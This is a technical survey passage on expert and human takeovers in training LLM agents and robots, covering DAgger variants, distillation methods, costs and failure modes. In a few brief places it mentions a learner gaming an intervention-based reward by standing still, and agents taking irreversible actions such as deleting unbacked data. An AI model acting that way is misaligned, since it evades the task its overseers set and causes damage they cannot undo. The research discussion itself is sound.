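The triggers also differ. Relay-OPD's expert takes over where the learner is about to continue a doubtful argument, so a delay there leaves a mistake uncorrected for longer. Lauffer and colleagues choose the step at random, so an early switch may come before anything has gone wrong. If a learner has a 5% chance per turn of making its first serious mistake, 86% of rollouts are still free of serious mistakes after turn 3, but only 31% are after turn 23. Both results would then fit the rule that the expert should act soon after the first serious mistake, whenever that happens.

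Finally, the two experiments measure different outcomes. Relay-OPD's delay test counts how many solutions the expert rescues, with no training, while the coding experiment tests the learner alone after training. Early help tends to rescue more solutions because more of the task is left to complete. A late takeover can still improve training, even if the rescue fails, as long as the expert shows good actions in states the learner will reach again.

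Comparing results on ALFWorld provides a partial check because the type of task stays roughly constant. In VH-GPO, trying late states first gave a trained score 3.9 points higher than trying states in random order. UOPD's single-turn experiment measured rescues, and it probably favored early help unintentionally. Help came at the first turn with confidence in the lowest quarter, which would come after about four eligible turns if such turns were spread at random. Most of the unaided rollouts failed and ran to the 50-turn limit, so a random turn would fall near turn 25 on average. Some of the benefit credited to low confidence may therefore come from helping early.

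Results from FutureBridge-OPD also suggest helping early. Its check accepted 39.7% of expert turns at the learner's first turn, 18.6% at the second and about 4–7% later. But that first turn often follows part of a replayed demonstration, so it isn't necessarily early in the task. The check also favors text to which the expert assigns high probability, and the learner may produce such text more easily while the history still resembles the expert's.

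These results suggest that the trigger and the outcome measure explain more of the conflict than the subject matter does. No experiment varies all three separately, and the coding result is small enough to be due to chance.

### When an adaptive rule is worth its cost

On-policy distillation already needs the expert's token probabilities, so using them to time takeovers adds little computation. UOPD took 11.5% longer to train than plain distillation on ALFWorld and 14.7% longer on WebShop, including the expert's turns. Adaptive timing is well worth the extra training time, since random takeovers at the same rate did worse than no takeovers.

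Watching the learner adds a large cost when a developer pays a commercial expert for supervised takeovers. A random five-turn takeover at turn 20 costs 45,100 units at the earlier prices. If the expert also reads every learner turn up to that point to decide when to act, the total rises to about 67,600, or 50% more, even without counting the cost of writing its verdicts. Watching a 40-turn rollout that needs no help costs about 120,000 units and yields no training examples. The developer would do better to use a cheap model to watch, or to look for repeated actions, which costs nothing. DASH-OPD's results suggest that a repetition rule alone brings only a modest gain. Removing it left the 1.7B learner's ALFWorld score unchanged and lowered the 4B learner's by 2.2 points.

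The case for an adaptive return is weaker, because none of these experiments compares it with a fixed K of three to five turns under the same trigger. VH-GPO's tests of return points added less than 1% to the tokens its 7B learner generated, and the expert's recoveries added about another 1% to 2%, but the method handled at most two failed tasks per update. Each test runs the learner to the end of the task, which is quick in a text simulation of a kitchen, but a software agent may have to rebuild a project and rerun the project's tests every time. FutureBridge-OPD's shorter check is harder to justify so far. The check and the expert's turn together made training 15% to 41% slower than the curriculum alone, and the gain of about two points could be due to chance.

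## Human takeovers in robot learning

A person who takes over a moving robot has to notice the trouble, take the controls and respond while the situation is still changing, whereas a language model that takes over a task can read the full history before it acts. People also tire, and they can't watch many robots at once. Much of the robotics research on takeovers therefore concerns how to get useful corrections from limited human attention.

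### Why people need the controls

The original DAgger works poorly with human drivers because they give worse labels when their steering doesn't move the car. Kelly and colleagues argue that sharing control at random also causes problems. If the car executes the driver's steering with probability β at each step and the learner's otherwise, it follows only some of the driver's movements, and the steering seems to lag. Drivers then tend to overcorrect, much as pilots can set an aircraft oscillating through repeated overcorrection. A higher β gives the driver more control but makes the data more like ordinary demonstrations, and a suitable value is hard to know in advance.

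HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) does not use β. Instead, the person decides when to take over and when to hand back control. In the test car, the driver took control by turning the wheel and gave it back by pressing a button.

The task was to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road. Every method started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human labels and then collected up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In the road test, which used a real car and simulated parked cars, the cloned policy left the road six times and had one collision. DAgger's policy left the road once and had one collision, and HG-DAgger's stayed on the road without a collision. The reported collision rates imply that the first two policies drove only about a kilometer each, so these counts are weak evidence. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily, while DAgger became unstable in later rounds, as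 the person's share of control fell. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the labels were getting worse, but they didn't measure label quality separately.

The timing of takeovers also helped identify where the policy was likely to fail. The learner was a group of networks, and the disagreement among their outputs was the measure of doubt. The danger threshold was the average doubt at the most recent quarter of takeovers. In simulation, the trained policy collided about 12 times as often per meter when drives began in states above this threshold as when they began below it.

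HG-DAgger still needs someone to watch the whole time. Kelly and colleagues consider it unsuitable for tasks in which a person can't recognize danger and react quickly.

### Letting the robot ask for help

In robot-gated methods, the robot decides when to hand over control. *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Zhang and Cho, 2016) introduced an early example, SafeDAgger. A classifier predicts, without querying the expert, whether the learner's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a fixed amount. The expert takes over only in the states the classifier flags, and only those states enter the training data.

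In a racing simulator, SafeDAgger's learner completed every test lap after three rounds and a total of 70,000 new labels. DAgger trained on the same number of labels, picked at random from a much larger collection, and improved more slowly. Even the starting policy completed every lap when it could hand over to the expert, which drove 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic.

This expert was a program that could take the wheel instantly, while a person needs some warning. In an additional run, Zhang and Cho had the classifier predict deviations one second ahead and saw a similar trend.

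A single threshold can also make control flicker back and forth. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measure the burden on the person as

B = L · C + D,

where C is the number of switches in either direction, D is the number of actions the person takes, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. If L is 5, ten takeovers of two actions each cost 20 · 5 + 20 = 120. Two takeovers of ten actions each cost only 4 · 5 + 20 = 40, although the person acts equally often.

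LazyDAgger therefore uses hysteresis, like DASH-OPD. The robot hands over control when it predicts a large difference between its action and the person's, and takes control back only once the difference falls below a second, lower threshold. While the person is acting, the robot can measure this difference instead of predicting it. LazyDAgger also adds small random disturbances to the person's movements so that the data cover more positions near those where the robot needed help.

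LazyDAgger needed 60% fewer switches than SafeDAgger, both on three simulated control tasks and when a physical robot handled fabric. But it needed more expert actions in a simulated fabric-smoothing task, so whether it saves time there depends on L, the time a switch takes. For example, a method that takes 60 extra actions to avoid 20 switches saves time only if each switch takes longer than three actions.

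A gripper can cross empty space by many routes, but a small deviation near an object can ruin the grasp, so a large difference between two actions isn't always dangerous. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore triggers a takeover when either novelty or risk is high. Novelty is measured by how much several policies, each trained on a different sample of the data, disagree about the next action. Risk is 1 minus an estimate of the robot's chance of reaching its goal, with later success counting for less. The robot resumes control when its proposed action is close to the person's and the risk is below its median across the states the robot has visited.

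The person sets a budget for help requests, such as 1% of steps. ThriftyDAgger then sets each threshold at the level that 1% of the robot's past states exceed. Because either signal can trigger a request, the two thresholds together would flag between 1% and 2% of those states. The budget limits how often the robot requests help, but not how long each takeover lasts.

In a user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while doing a separate concentration task. Compared with the next best algorithm, ThriftyDAgger improved the robots' performance by 80% and the people's by 58%. The sample is small, but the study measures how much supervision interferes with a person's other work, which a study with a simulated expert can't do.

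### Learning from the takeover itself

HG-DAgger copies the person's actions during a takeover and discards what the robot did alone. Other methods also learn from the fact that the person intervened, or from when they did so.

The simplest change is to give interventions more weight in training, as Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues did in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning Using Remote Teleoperation* (2020). The rationale is that people tend to intervene at a task's bottlenecks (Zhao, Li and colleagues, *TimelyDAgger*, 2026). In *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026), Zhu, Yao and colleagues use a similar weighting for a robot with two 20-joint hands, drawing half of every training batch from the newest corrections. With 50 corrections and 200 demonstrations, each correction gets four times the weight of a demonstration.

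Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treat non-intervention as approval. They assume that the person takes over as soon as the robot's behavior stops being good enough. The learner assigns each action a in state s a score Q(s, a) and chooses the action with the lowest score. Training imposes three conditions, with B as a fixed threshold:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for actions that the person let pass
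- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's last actions before the takeover
- Q(s, a_expert) < Q(s, a) for every other action a in the states where the person was in control

If B is 0, an approved action with a score of 0.3 adds 0.3 to the training loss, and a rejected action with a score of −0.2 adds 0.2. The robot can take a different line around a track than the person would, as long as it stays where the person sees no need to intervene. Spencer and colleagues report that a driving robot learned from scratch to avoid collisions with about one minute of human control.

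The method depends heavily on the person's reactions. If it rejects too few of the actions before a takeover, it treats the original mistake as approved, and if it rejects too many, it penalizes good driving. If the supervisor is distracted and doesn't take over, the method treats every action as approved.

RLIF, a reinforcement learning method, treats each intervention as a negative reward. Suppose the reward is −1 when the person takes over and 0 at every other step, and each step of delay multiplies its effect by 0.9. An action two steps before a takeover then has a value of −0.81, and one ten steps before has a value of −0.35. Because the penalty shrinks gradually for earlier actions, the developer doesn't have to decide exactly where the mistake began. The learner also doesn't have to imitate the person, so it could in principle outperform them. But it learns only to avoid takeovers,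 so it could learn to stand still instead of doing the task if the supervisor tolerates that.

### Too early and too late

Zhao and colleagues tested how the timing of a takeover affects learning. In a simulated drawer task, the robot had to grasp an object in an unfamiliar pose. A simulated expert took over at one of six fixed steps and finished the task, and every learner trained on the same number of expert actions. Learners succeeded 42% of the time when the expert had acted from the start during training, and 78% when it had taken over at step 80.

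Early takeovers use many expert actions on things the robot can already do, such as opening the drawer. Later takeovers also produce shorter recordings, so the same number of expert actions covers more episodes. In a 160-step task, taking over at step 80 instead of at the start would double the number of episodes. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of having more episodes from the benefit of concentrating on the difficult part.

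Taking over only after a robot fails can train it less well than giving full demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues approximated a human supervisor with a rule that hands over control after a failure. With equal numbers of expert actions, learners trained this way did worse than those trained on full demonstrations in 12 of 15 combinations of task and robot model. A real supervisor may anticipate failures, so the rule probably exaggerates the delay. On a physical robot that had to plug in a cable, human-gated takeovers beat demonstrations, but the paper reports only selected sequences of 30 trials.

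TimelyDAgger uses the expert's first movements to adjust its threshold for requesting help in later episodes. If the expert starts by undoing the robot's last motion, help came too late, and the robot asks earlier next time. If the robot would have made nearly the same movements as the expert, the robot waits longer before asking. TimelyDAgger led in 13 of the 15 combinations.

Moving the robot back to an earlier position can also compensate for an operator's slow reactions. Zhu and colleagues' system stores the robot's positions from the last five seconds, and the operator chooses one to return to before taking over. The operator's hand must also match the robot's. Otherwise the robot's fingers jump to a new pose, and the recording begins with the operator realigning their hand, which the learner would then imitate. A display helps the operator match the pose, and the software then shifts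 control of the fingers gradually over two seconds.

This fails when the robot's position doesn't determine the object's. One task was to rotate a marker within one hand. Moving the fingers back doesn't put the marker back where it was, so Zhu and colleagues couldn't collect any corrections for this task.

In *RaC* (2025), which deals with long tasks, each intervention has a recovery segment, in which the person steers the robot back to a familiar situation, and a correction segment, in which the person completes the current subtask. The learner trains on both. Zhao and colleagues consider such recovery movements a poor use of expert actions. But a deployed robot has no one to rewind it, and it is more likely to need to recover during a longer task. Training on recoveries therefore suits robots that must handle the failures that remain, while rewinding is better for teaching them to avoid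 a particular failure.

### Are corrections worth the extra time?

Zhu and colleagues also compared corrections with extra demonstrations. They started with 200 demonstrations for each task, then collected two rounds of 50 corrections, retraining the policy after each round. They trained other policies on 250 and 300 demonstrations instead. The corrected policies did better at both dataset sizes on all four tasks that allowed takeovers.

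The largest reported gain was on a task where the robot had to pass a marker from one hand to the other. The first 50 corrections raised its success rate from 10% to 65%, or from 2 to 13 of 20 trials. The next 50 added one more success, raising the rate to 70%.

Corrections take longer to collect than demonstrations, however, so equal numbers of episodes can require different amounts of work. Zhu and colleagues estimate that 100 demonstrations take 2.0 hours of a worker's time and 100 corrections take 3.9, because someone has to watch the robot and wait for it to need help. The set of 300 episodes that included corrections therefore took about 7.9 hours, enough for 395 demonstrations. For three of the four tasks, the team trained demonstration-only policies on at most 300 demonstrations. The results show that a correction teaches more than a demonstration, but for those tasks they don't show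 that it teaches more per hour of a worker's time.

Reinforcement learning made better use of the operator's time than further corrections did. A small network learned to adjust the corrected policy's movements, using only the operator's judgment of whether each attempt had failed. After 150 attempts, which took about 1.8 hours of human time, the robot passed the marker successfully in all 20 trials. Spending the same time on more corrections raised success only to about 75%. The reinforcement learning step needs a reasonably good starting policy. Zhu and colleagues saw little improvement when the initial success rate was below about 20%.

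### Replacing the person in simulation

If a simulator can restore earlier states, a program can collect corrections without anyone watching. In *SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), language-model agents write checks that track a robot's progress through a task. As the robot works, the simulator saves its latest state at each stage. If the attempt fails, a motion-planning program tries to finish the task from the most advanced stage, then from earlier ones if necessary.

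Compared with a simpler system that saved a state every 50 steps and tried the newest one first, tracking progress reduced recovery attempts on seven tasks from 3,781 to 945. The share of failed runs that the planner rescued rose from 93.4% to 98.9%. Some of these rescues may amount to full demonstrations, because the planner can restart the task if it fails from every later state.

Wang and colleagues then tested four ways to train on the data. The starting policy, trained on 50 demonstrations per task, succeeded 67.3% of the time.

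| Training method | States saved every 50 steps | States saved by task stage |
|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger: imitate the corrections | 80.2% | 82.1% |
| RECAP: also estimate how promising each state is | 66.6% | 76.5% |
| FlowPRO: prefer corrected actions to failed ones, with a limit on the preference | 76.1% | 71.9% |
| DPO+SFT: prefer corrected actions and imitate | 62.6% | 63.1% |

Copying the corrections, as HG-DAgger does, worked best with both datasets, even though the other methods also used the failed attempts. An improved version of RECAP reached 79.4%, still below HG-DAgger. The experiment didn't include Expert Intervention Learning or RLIF, but it shows that using more information from failures doesn't necessarily produce a better robot. Better-chosen starting points improved HG-DAgger by about two points, which is less than the drop in recovery attempts might suggest and small enough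 to be due to chance.

SimPT does not need a person to watch the rollouts and react in time, but it relies on exact object positions and restorable states, which a physical robot usually lacks. Its planner is also more consistent than a person.

### When corrections contradict each other

People often act on things the robot can't observe. An operator may pause to think, or line up a part twice before feeling ready to insert it. If the robot sees only the last two camera frames, those frames don't show how long it has paused or how many times it has lined up the part. The same view is then followed by waiting in one recording and by moving in another.

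*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this problem with a program that assembled furniture in simulation. One version of the program acted only on what the robot could see. Another imitated human habits by pausing for up to 16 steps and repeating some alignment movements up to three times. The researchers trained robots on 200 demonstrations from each version, then ran three rounds of HG-DAgger with 40 corrections per round. They marked by hand where each takeover should begin, and the program supplied the correction.

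The corrections mostly fixed basic errors, such as missed insertions. But robots that learned from the humanlike program still got stuck waiting or repeatedly lining up the same part. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the corrections may even have reinforced this problem, because they contained the same hidden habits as the demonstrations.

Giving the robot a longer memory is a more direct remedy. With 1,000 humanlike demonstrations and no corrections, the best robots that saw 12 to 20 past frames succeeded 93.2% of the time, compared with 90.6% for the best robot that saw two. They also avoided dithering without committing to several movements at a time, so they could respond sooner when something went wrong.

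## Where takeovers fail in long tasks

The furniture-assembling robots learned little from corrections that depended on things they couldn't see. Language-model agents can have the same problem, and long tasks cause several others. Some of these failures appear in training experiments, while others follow from theory or simple arithmetic and haven't been tested directly.

| What goes wrong | Main evidence | Effect of a longer task |
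|---|---|---|
| The expert can't undo a mistake | Theory and a count of tools | More chances to make one, and often more to lose |
| The learner is too weak to start | Training experiments | Worse for agents |
| The learner's history misleads the expert | Experiments, mostly in mathematics | Disputed |
| The expert knows or can do more than the learner | Theory and experiments | Total loss grows |
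| The learner relies on rescue | Training experiments | Probably worse |
| The data are out of date | Mostly theory | Probably worse |
| There is no expert, snapshot or check | Practical limits | Higher costs |

### Mistakes the expert can't undo

DAgger's bound becomes quadratic in the episode length T again when even the expert can't recover from a mistake, for example when the coding agent deletes the only copy of a file and every later turn counts as a loss. *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) proves that in such tasks an error rate of κ in a single state can cause a loss on the order of κT², even with expert feedback on the learner's own states. To keep the loss proportional to T, the learner's error rate would have to shrink in proportion to 1/T.

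If only the final result counts, one mistake can at worst make the whole task fail, so the loss grows more slowly with task length. Long tasks are still riskier. If each turn has a 0.1% chance of a fatal action, the chance of at least one is 6% over 60 turns and 45% over 600. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action limits which corrections are possible later.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) points out that a developer can always shorten an agent's transcript but can't always undo the agent's changes to the outside world. An agent can cancel a ticket for a fee, but it can't recover unique data that had no backup. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted 536 tools that agents can call into five classes by how reversible their effects are, and put 115 (21%) in the least reversible class, which includes sending content to outsiders. When Sufi reviewed 148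 of these draft labels with AI help, 73 ratings differed, and 67 of those changes moved the tool to a less reversible class. The count also doesn't show how often agents use each tool.

A backup restores the earlier situation only if it is complete, the agent has permission to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, restoring it can do new damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a whole saved file erased edits that someone else had made in the meantime. A program that merged the versions kept those edits when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve.

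Several systems let an agent go back and try again. *AgentRewind* (2026) returns execution to an earlier state. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also chooses what the agent should remember from the failed attempt, and reports average success rates up to 6.57 percentage points above those of other methods. In training, a disposable copy of the environment makes rewinding easy. But if an expert takes over from a point before the agent deleted a file, the expert shows how to avoid the deletion, and the data contain no examples of what to do once the file is gone.

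For a deployed agent, the expert has to step in before the irreversible action. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 ordinary runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet under a policy that requires approval before any tool call whose effects might not be exactly reversible. The policy would have required about 1.6 approvals per run. An expert could manage that many, but these runs averaged only about seven tool calls.

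The usual sign of an irreversible mistake is that experts keep failing from the same point. But experts can also keep failing because the learner's transcript misled them. To check which is happening, a developer could give a fresh expert the environment as the learner left it, without the transcript. If the fresh expert also fails, the environment is probably the problem.

### Learners too weak to produce useful rollouts

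On-policy distillation trains on whatever the learner writes, so a very weak learner can make its own training data worse. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports this for Qwen3 learners of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters with a 30-billion-parameter expert. On ALFWorld, the KL divergence between learner and expert rose during training instead of falling, and the success rate dropped almost to zero.

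With other learners, KL also rose from turn to turn within a rollout, much as perplexity did in the Guided-OPD experiments. The reason could again be unreliable expert feedback in unfamiliar states, or the learner may be unable to imitate the expert there.

Their remedy, TCOD, starts with a few learner turns and gradually adds more. One version stops each rollout after the learner's first k turns. The other replays the opening of a successful expert rollout and lets the learner take over for about the last k turns. In the standard setting, k at training step n is

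k = 1 + ⌊n/2⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. The learner therefore reaches a 30-turn limit at step 58.

Averaged over ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, the 1.7B learner collapsed under ordinary distillation, solving only 0.2% of tasks, but solved about 18.6% with either version of TCOD. A 4B learner did not collapse under ordinary distillation, and TCOD raised its success rate only from 27.6% to about 29.5%. Even a 1.7B learner doesn't always collapse. In the Guided-OPD experiments, which used the same three environments and model sizes, a 1.7B learner solved 16.1% of tasks after ordinary distillation, presumably because the training setup was different.

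Takeovers don't necessarily prevent such a collapse. *Interpolated Policy Distillation* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a 0.6B learner on mathematics with Relay-OPD, in which the expert writes a few paragraphs when it would reconsider and the learner would not.

| Training step | Distillation loss | Answers that hit the length limit | Expert's share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.635 | 3.1% | 2.65% |
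| 15 | 0.240 | 40.6% | 0.38% |
| 30 | 0.017 | 95.3% | 0.02% |
| 400 | 0.084 | 87.5% | 0.02% |

Here the expert's share fell because the learner's broken text seldom triggered a takeover. The share also fell in Relay-OPD's successful runs, so its fall can look like progress, as can the falling loss. The length of the answers and the entropy of the learner's predictions, a measure of how varied its choices are, were signs of the failure. Entropy dropped from 2.659 to 0.005 in 30 steps.

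This run used a higher learning rate and did not clip extreme training signals. With its recommended settings, Relay-OPD averaged 37.0% on four benchmarks for the same learner, compared with 27.8% for ordinary distillation. The collapse therefore shows that the method is sensitive to its settings.

Shi and colleagues propose replacing the trigger with a mixture of the two models. Each token comes from the distribution

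m = (1 − γ)π + γp_E,

where π is the learner's distribution, p_E is the expert's and γ is usually 0.1. A faster procedure with the same result lets the learner propose tokens and replaces some of them with the expert's. The chance of a replacement is γ times the total variation distance between the models, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities. The expert thus steps in more often where the models disagree, but on at most 10% of tokens. This method averaged 38.5% on the same benchmarks.

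An expert takeover may not rescue a learner that is already looping. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the expert may also assign a high probability to another repetition. The near-zero loss at step 30 suggests that the two models were making nearly the same predictions on worthless text. Preventing the collapse is probably easier than repairing it, which is another reason to begin with demonstrations.

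### Experts misled by the history they inherit

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, measured how much an expert's accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks drops when it has to continue a learner's partial solution. They cut a 1.7B learner's solutions after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the text and let a 4B expert continue from each point. The expert could not delete anything the learner had written.

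They also trained two improved versions of the expert. They trained one to solve problems from the start, using ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other to finish the learner's partial solutions, with a reward for a correct final answer. The last column of the table gives the learner's own score after training with takeovers by each expert.

| Expert | Accuracy from the start | Accuracy from learner's text | Gap | Trained learner |
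|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.80% | 53.66% | 4.14 | 45.33% |
| Practiced from the start | 61.60% | 54.15% | 7.45 | 45.35% |
| Practiced on learner's text | 60.20% | 56.70% | 3.50 | 47.65% |

Ordinary practice made the expert almost four points better at solving problems, but the learner gained nothing. When the expert practiced on the learner's text instead, the learner improved by 2.3 points, although this expert was slightly worse at solving problems alone. A developer who chooses an expert by its benchmark score may therefore choose badly. Measuring how often each candidate succeeds from the learner's partial work is a better test.

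The prepared expert led the one with ordinary practice by about one point at the two early cuts and about four at the two later ones, which fits the idea that a longer inherited history is harder to handle. The learner also improved by 1.9 points when the expert only scored the learner's text, so preparation helps even without takeovers.

Liao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay*, express the trade-off as a bound. Let ρ be the distribution of histories used in training at some turn and d_π the distribution that the learner reaches alone. The difference between the training loss and the loss the developer would ideally minimize is at most

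2B · TV(d_π, ρ) + E_ρ[e(h)],

where B is the largest possible loss, TV is the total variation distance and e(h) is the error caused by using the expert's advice at history h instead of ideal advice. The learner's own histories make the first term zero but may give a large e(h). The expert's histories do the opposite. A takeover produces histories somewhere in between.

ReOPD uses recorded expert histories and concentrates on early turns. The learner writes one action after each selected history, and the expert scores it. The chance of selecting turn t is proportional to κ^t, where κ is at most 1. If κ is 0.9, turn 20 is selected 13.5% as often as turn 1, and turn 60 only 0.2% as often. ReOPD improved on ordinary distillation in mathematics when the expert was much stronger than the learner, and roughly matched it on search tasks. In a long task, though, a steeply decaying schedule almost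 eliminates training on late turns.

Zhao and Yu (2026), in *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer*, dispute the claim that an expert can't recover from late states. They selected the turns from turn 5 on where a 4B learner disagreed most with a 9B expert, and let the expert take over eight times from each.

| | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's success from these states | 39.9% | 6.1% | 18.6% |
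| Expert's success from these states | 44.2% | 10.2% | 27.5% |
| Failures that at least one of eight takeovers rescued | 45.2% | 14.4% | 51.7% |

The expert does better than the learner from every group of states, so its knowledge remains useful, but the lead is modest and most single takeovers fail. On held-out tasks from a clean start, the same expert succeeds 63.1%, 33.5% and 32.0% of the time. Those rates aren't directly comparable with the takeover results, because late states with high disagreement probably come from harder episodes. The experiment shows that the expert can often recover, but doesn't rule out that the steps before the takeover also hurt its performance.

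Zhao and Yu attribute much of the trouble to how the expert scores text. Each extra search looks reasonable on its own, so ordinary distillation doesn't discourage it, and learners run out of turns. When they showed the expert one of its own successful takeovers, it gave a lower probability to the learner's hesitation and repeated searching.

They use this effect to repair the expert before distillation. The expert takes over from states where the untrained learner struggled, and a check selects the successful takeovers. The original expert then rescores the learner's text with the shortest successful takeover in its context. A copy of the expert learns to give the same scores without the takeover in its context.

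Compared with ordinary distillation, using the repaired expert raised the 4B learner's success rate from 65.8% to 81.9% on ALFWorld, from 34.6% to 55.9% on WebShop and from 34.6% to 47.8% on ScienceWorld. It also roughly halved the share of episodes that ran out of turns. These results show that takeovers can improve training even when the learner never imitates them directly. The repair required up to 19,200 takeover episodes for each combination of models and environment.

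The same experiments raise doubts about some other remedies. Zhao and Yu compared methods across 12 combinations of expert, learner and environment. The version of TCOD that starts with early turns beat ordinary distillation in seven combinations, Guided-OPD did so in six and FutureBridge-OPD in five. The repaired expert won in all 12, but Zhao and Yu invented that method and ran the tests themselves.

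### Experts that know or can do too much

An expert may act on information that the learner will never have. Researchers call the resulting loss the imitation gap. For example, a coding expert that has seen the correct patch can open the right file immediately. The learner, which hasn't seen the patch, has no way to know which file to open, and the expert's action doesn't show it how to search.

*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) illustrates the problem with a corridor. The learner starts in the middle and can see only one step ahead, while the expert knows which end has the goal and always walks straight toward it. The goal is equally often on the left and the right, so the learner sees each direction labeled correct equally often and learns to choose at random until it sees an end.

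Suppose each end is 10 steps away. A sensible learner walks in one direction, turns around if the goal isn't there, and needs 19 steps on average. The imitator averages 91 steps, 81 wandering before it sees an end and 10 more to reach the goal. If the corridor is twice as long, the sensible learner needs 39 steps and the imitator 381. More labels don't help, because the labels already describe correctly what the expert would do.

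*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) also points out that an expert who never explores can't provide demonstrations of how to explore. The learner may still match the expert if it can work out the information it lacks during the episode. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) proves that imitation on the learner's own states can then match or nearly match the expert's average performance, as long as the learner can recover from early errors.

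Extra information can also make an expert more useful. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2025) gave GPT-4o the locations of the objects in ALFWorld and had it correct an 8B learner's failed rollouts, with instructions to use the secret information without revealing it. The method, LEAP, collects labels as DAgger does.

After demonstrations alone, the learner solved 65.7% of tasks in unfamiliar settings. One round of corrections raised this to 91.0%, higher than the 65.7% that its expert, GPT-4o, solved without the secret information.

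The learner's success depended on how openly the expert used its secret information. The researchers wrote five prompts that encouraged the expert to use progressively more of it, and trained a learner with each. Success was 73.1% with the prompt that encouraged the least use, 91.0% with the middle prompt and 5.2% with the prompt that encouraged the most. In one task, with that last prompt, the expert told the learner to go straight to a particular stove burner because the kettle was there. With the middle prompt, it explained that kettles are more likely to be in cabinets or on countertops than in drawers, which the learner can apply elsewhere.

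LEAP's guarantee includes this cost. With J as expected reward and u as the recovery cost, it says that some policy in the sequence satisfies

J(π) ≥ J(π_E) − uT(ε_gap + γ_N).

ε_gap measures how far the expert's choices are from those of the best policy that lacks the secret information. The regret γ_N shrinks with more rounds, but ε_gap doesn't, so the loss the bound allows grows in proportion to T.

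A takeover could worsen the gap between what the expert and the learner know more than a label would, because the environment executes the expert's action. If the expert already knows where the kettle is, its action brings the kettle into view, and the rest of the search is missing from the data. A simple precaution is to give the expert only the learner's observations, or to discard turns whose reasoning includes facts that aren't in the history.

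A learner may also have the information it needs but lack the ability to use it. Choudhury and Sodhi trained two learners on command-line tasks with the same expert, which solved 71.3% of the tasks on its own. The 70B learner improved from 60.3% to 71.8%, while the 8B learner improved from 41.4% to 49.9%. An expert that demonstrates a longer but simpler method might help the smaller learner more than one that finds the most elegant command.

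### Learners that depend on rescue

An expert can hide a learner's weakness by repairing every mistake before the next part of the task. Suppose a task has 10 stages and the learner completes each one 90% of the time if the previous stages went well. If an expert fixes every failure, nearly all training episodes succeed, but the learner alone finishes the task only 35% of the time. With 20 stages, that falls to 12%. A large difference between success with and without help is the warning sign.

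The version of TCOD that begins near the end of a task is a useful test of whether such dependence lasts. At first, the learner acts only after the expert has done nearly everything, but by the end of training it does the whole task. Success without help rose steadily during training, and with the 1.7B and 4B learners the final averages were almost the same as for the version that never uses expert-prepared states. Starting from the expert's work therefore did no visible lasting harm.

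In the Guided-OPD experiments, constant expert help raised partial-credit scores but lowered the rate of complete solutions, so its benefit is less certain. Shi and colleagues found that reducing the expert's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 during training gave better results than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the learner's dependence on the expert, because the rising schedule also used much more expert text.

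Withdrawing help takes longer in long tasks. If TCOD adds one learner turn every two training steps, a 500-turn task needs 998 steps before the learner practices all of it. Adding more turns at a time would shorten this but risk the instability that TCOD is meant to prevent. Whatever the schedule, the developer should test the learner without an expert throughout training.

### Data that age as the learner changes

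Recovery data go out of date as the learner's mistakes change, and small changes add up over a long history. If the updated learner repeats the old one's choice 98% of the time at each turn, it reproduces a 20-turn history 67% of the time and a 60-turn history 30%. These figures overstate the damage when different histories lead to similar situations, such as when the learner reads the same files in a different order.

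Wang and colleagues discard rollouts from policies more than two versions old. They report that this limit best balanced fresh data against efficient use of rollouts, but it may not suit other training systems. Collecting new takeovers is a more thorough remedy, but also the most expensive.

Old histories seem less harmful when they are used to prepare the expert. Ma and colleagues prepared their expert using partial solutions from the initial learner only, yet it kept helping as the learner changed. It also raised a 0.6B learner's score by about 1.2 points, although it had practiced only on text from the 1.7B model. Zhao and Yu likewise repaired their experts using only the untrained learner's rollouts. Experts may learn general ways to handle flawed histories, while learners need examples closer to their current mistakes.

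Adding corrections doesn't guarantee steady progress either. In LEAP, the ALFWorld score went from 91.0% after one round to 83.6% after two and 91.8% after three, although each round added new corrections and kept the old ones. The cause is unclear, but a developer who stopped after round two and kept the newest learner would have had a policy seven points worse than the one from round one. Developers should therefore choose the policy that performs best on validation, as in the original DAgger.

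### No expert, no snapshot or no quick check

For the strongest models, a better expert may not exist. A model can sometimes teach itself if it gets extra information during training. In LEAP, an 8B learner corrected by a copy of itself that knew the objects' locations reached 91.8% on ALFWorld, the same as when GPT-4o corrected it. On WebShop, self-correction helped but did not beat GPT-4o acting alone. Most of the benefit in ALFWorld apparently comes from the extra information, because finding objects is the main difficulty there.

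Zhao and Yu also let a 4B model repair and teach a copy of itself, without secret information. It reached 72.7% on ALFWorld, compared with 49.9% when the unrepaired model was the expert. This works only if some of the model's own takeovers succeed, because otherwise there is nothing to select.

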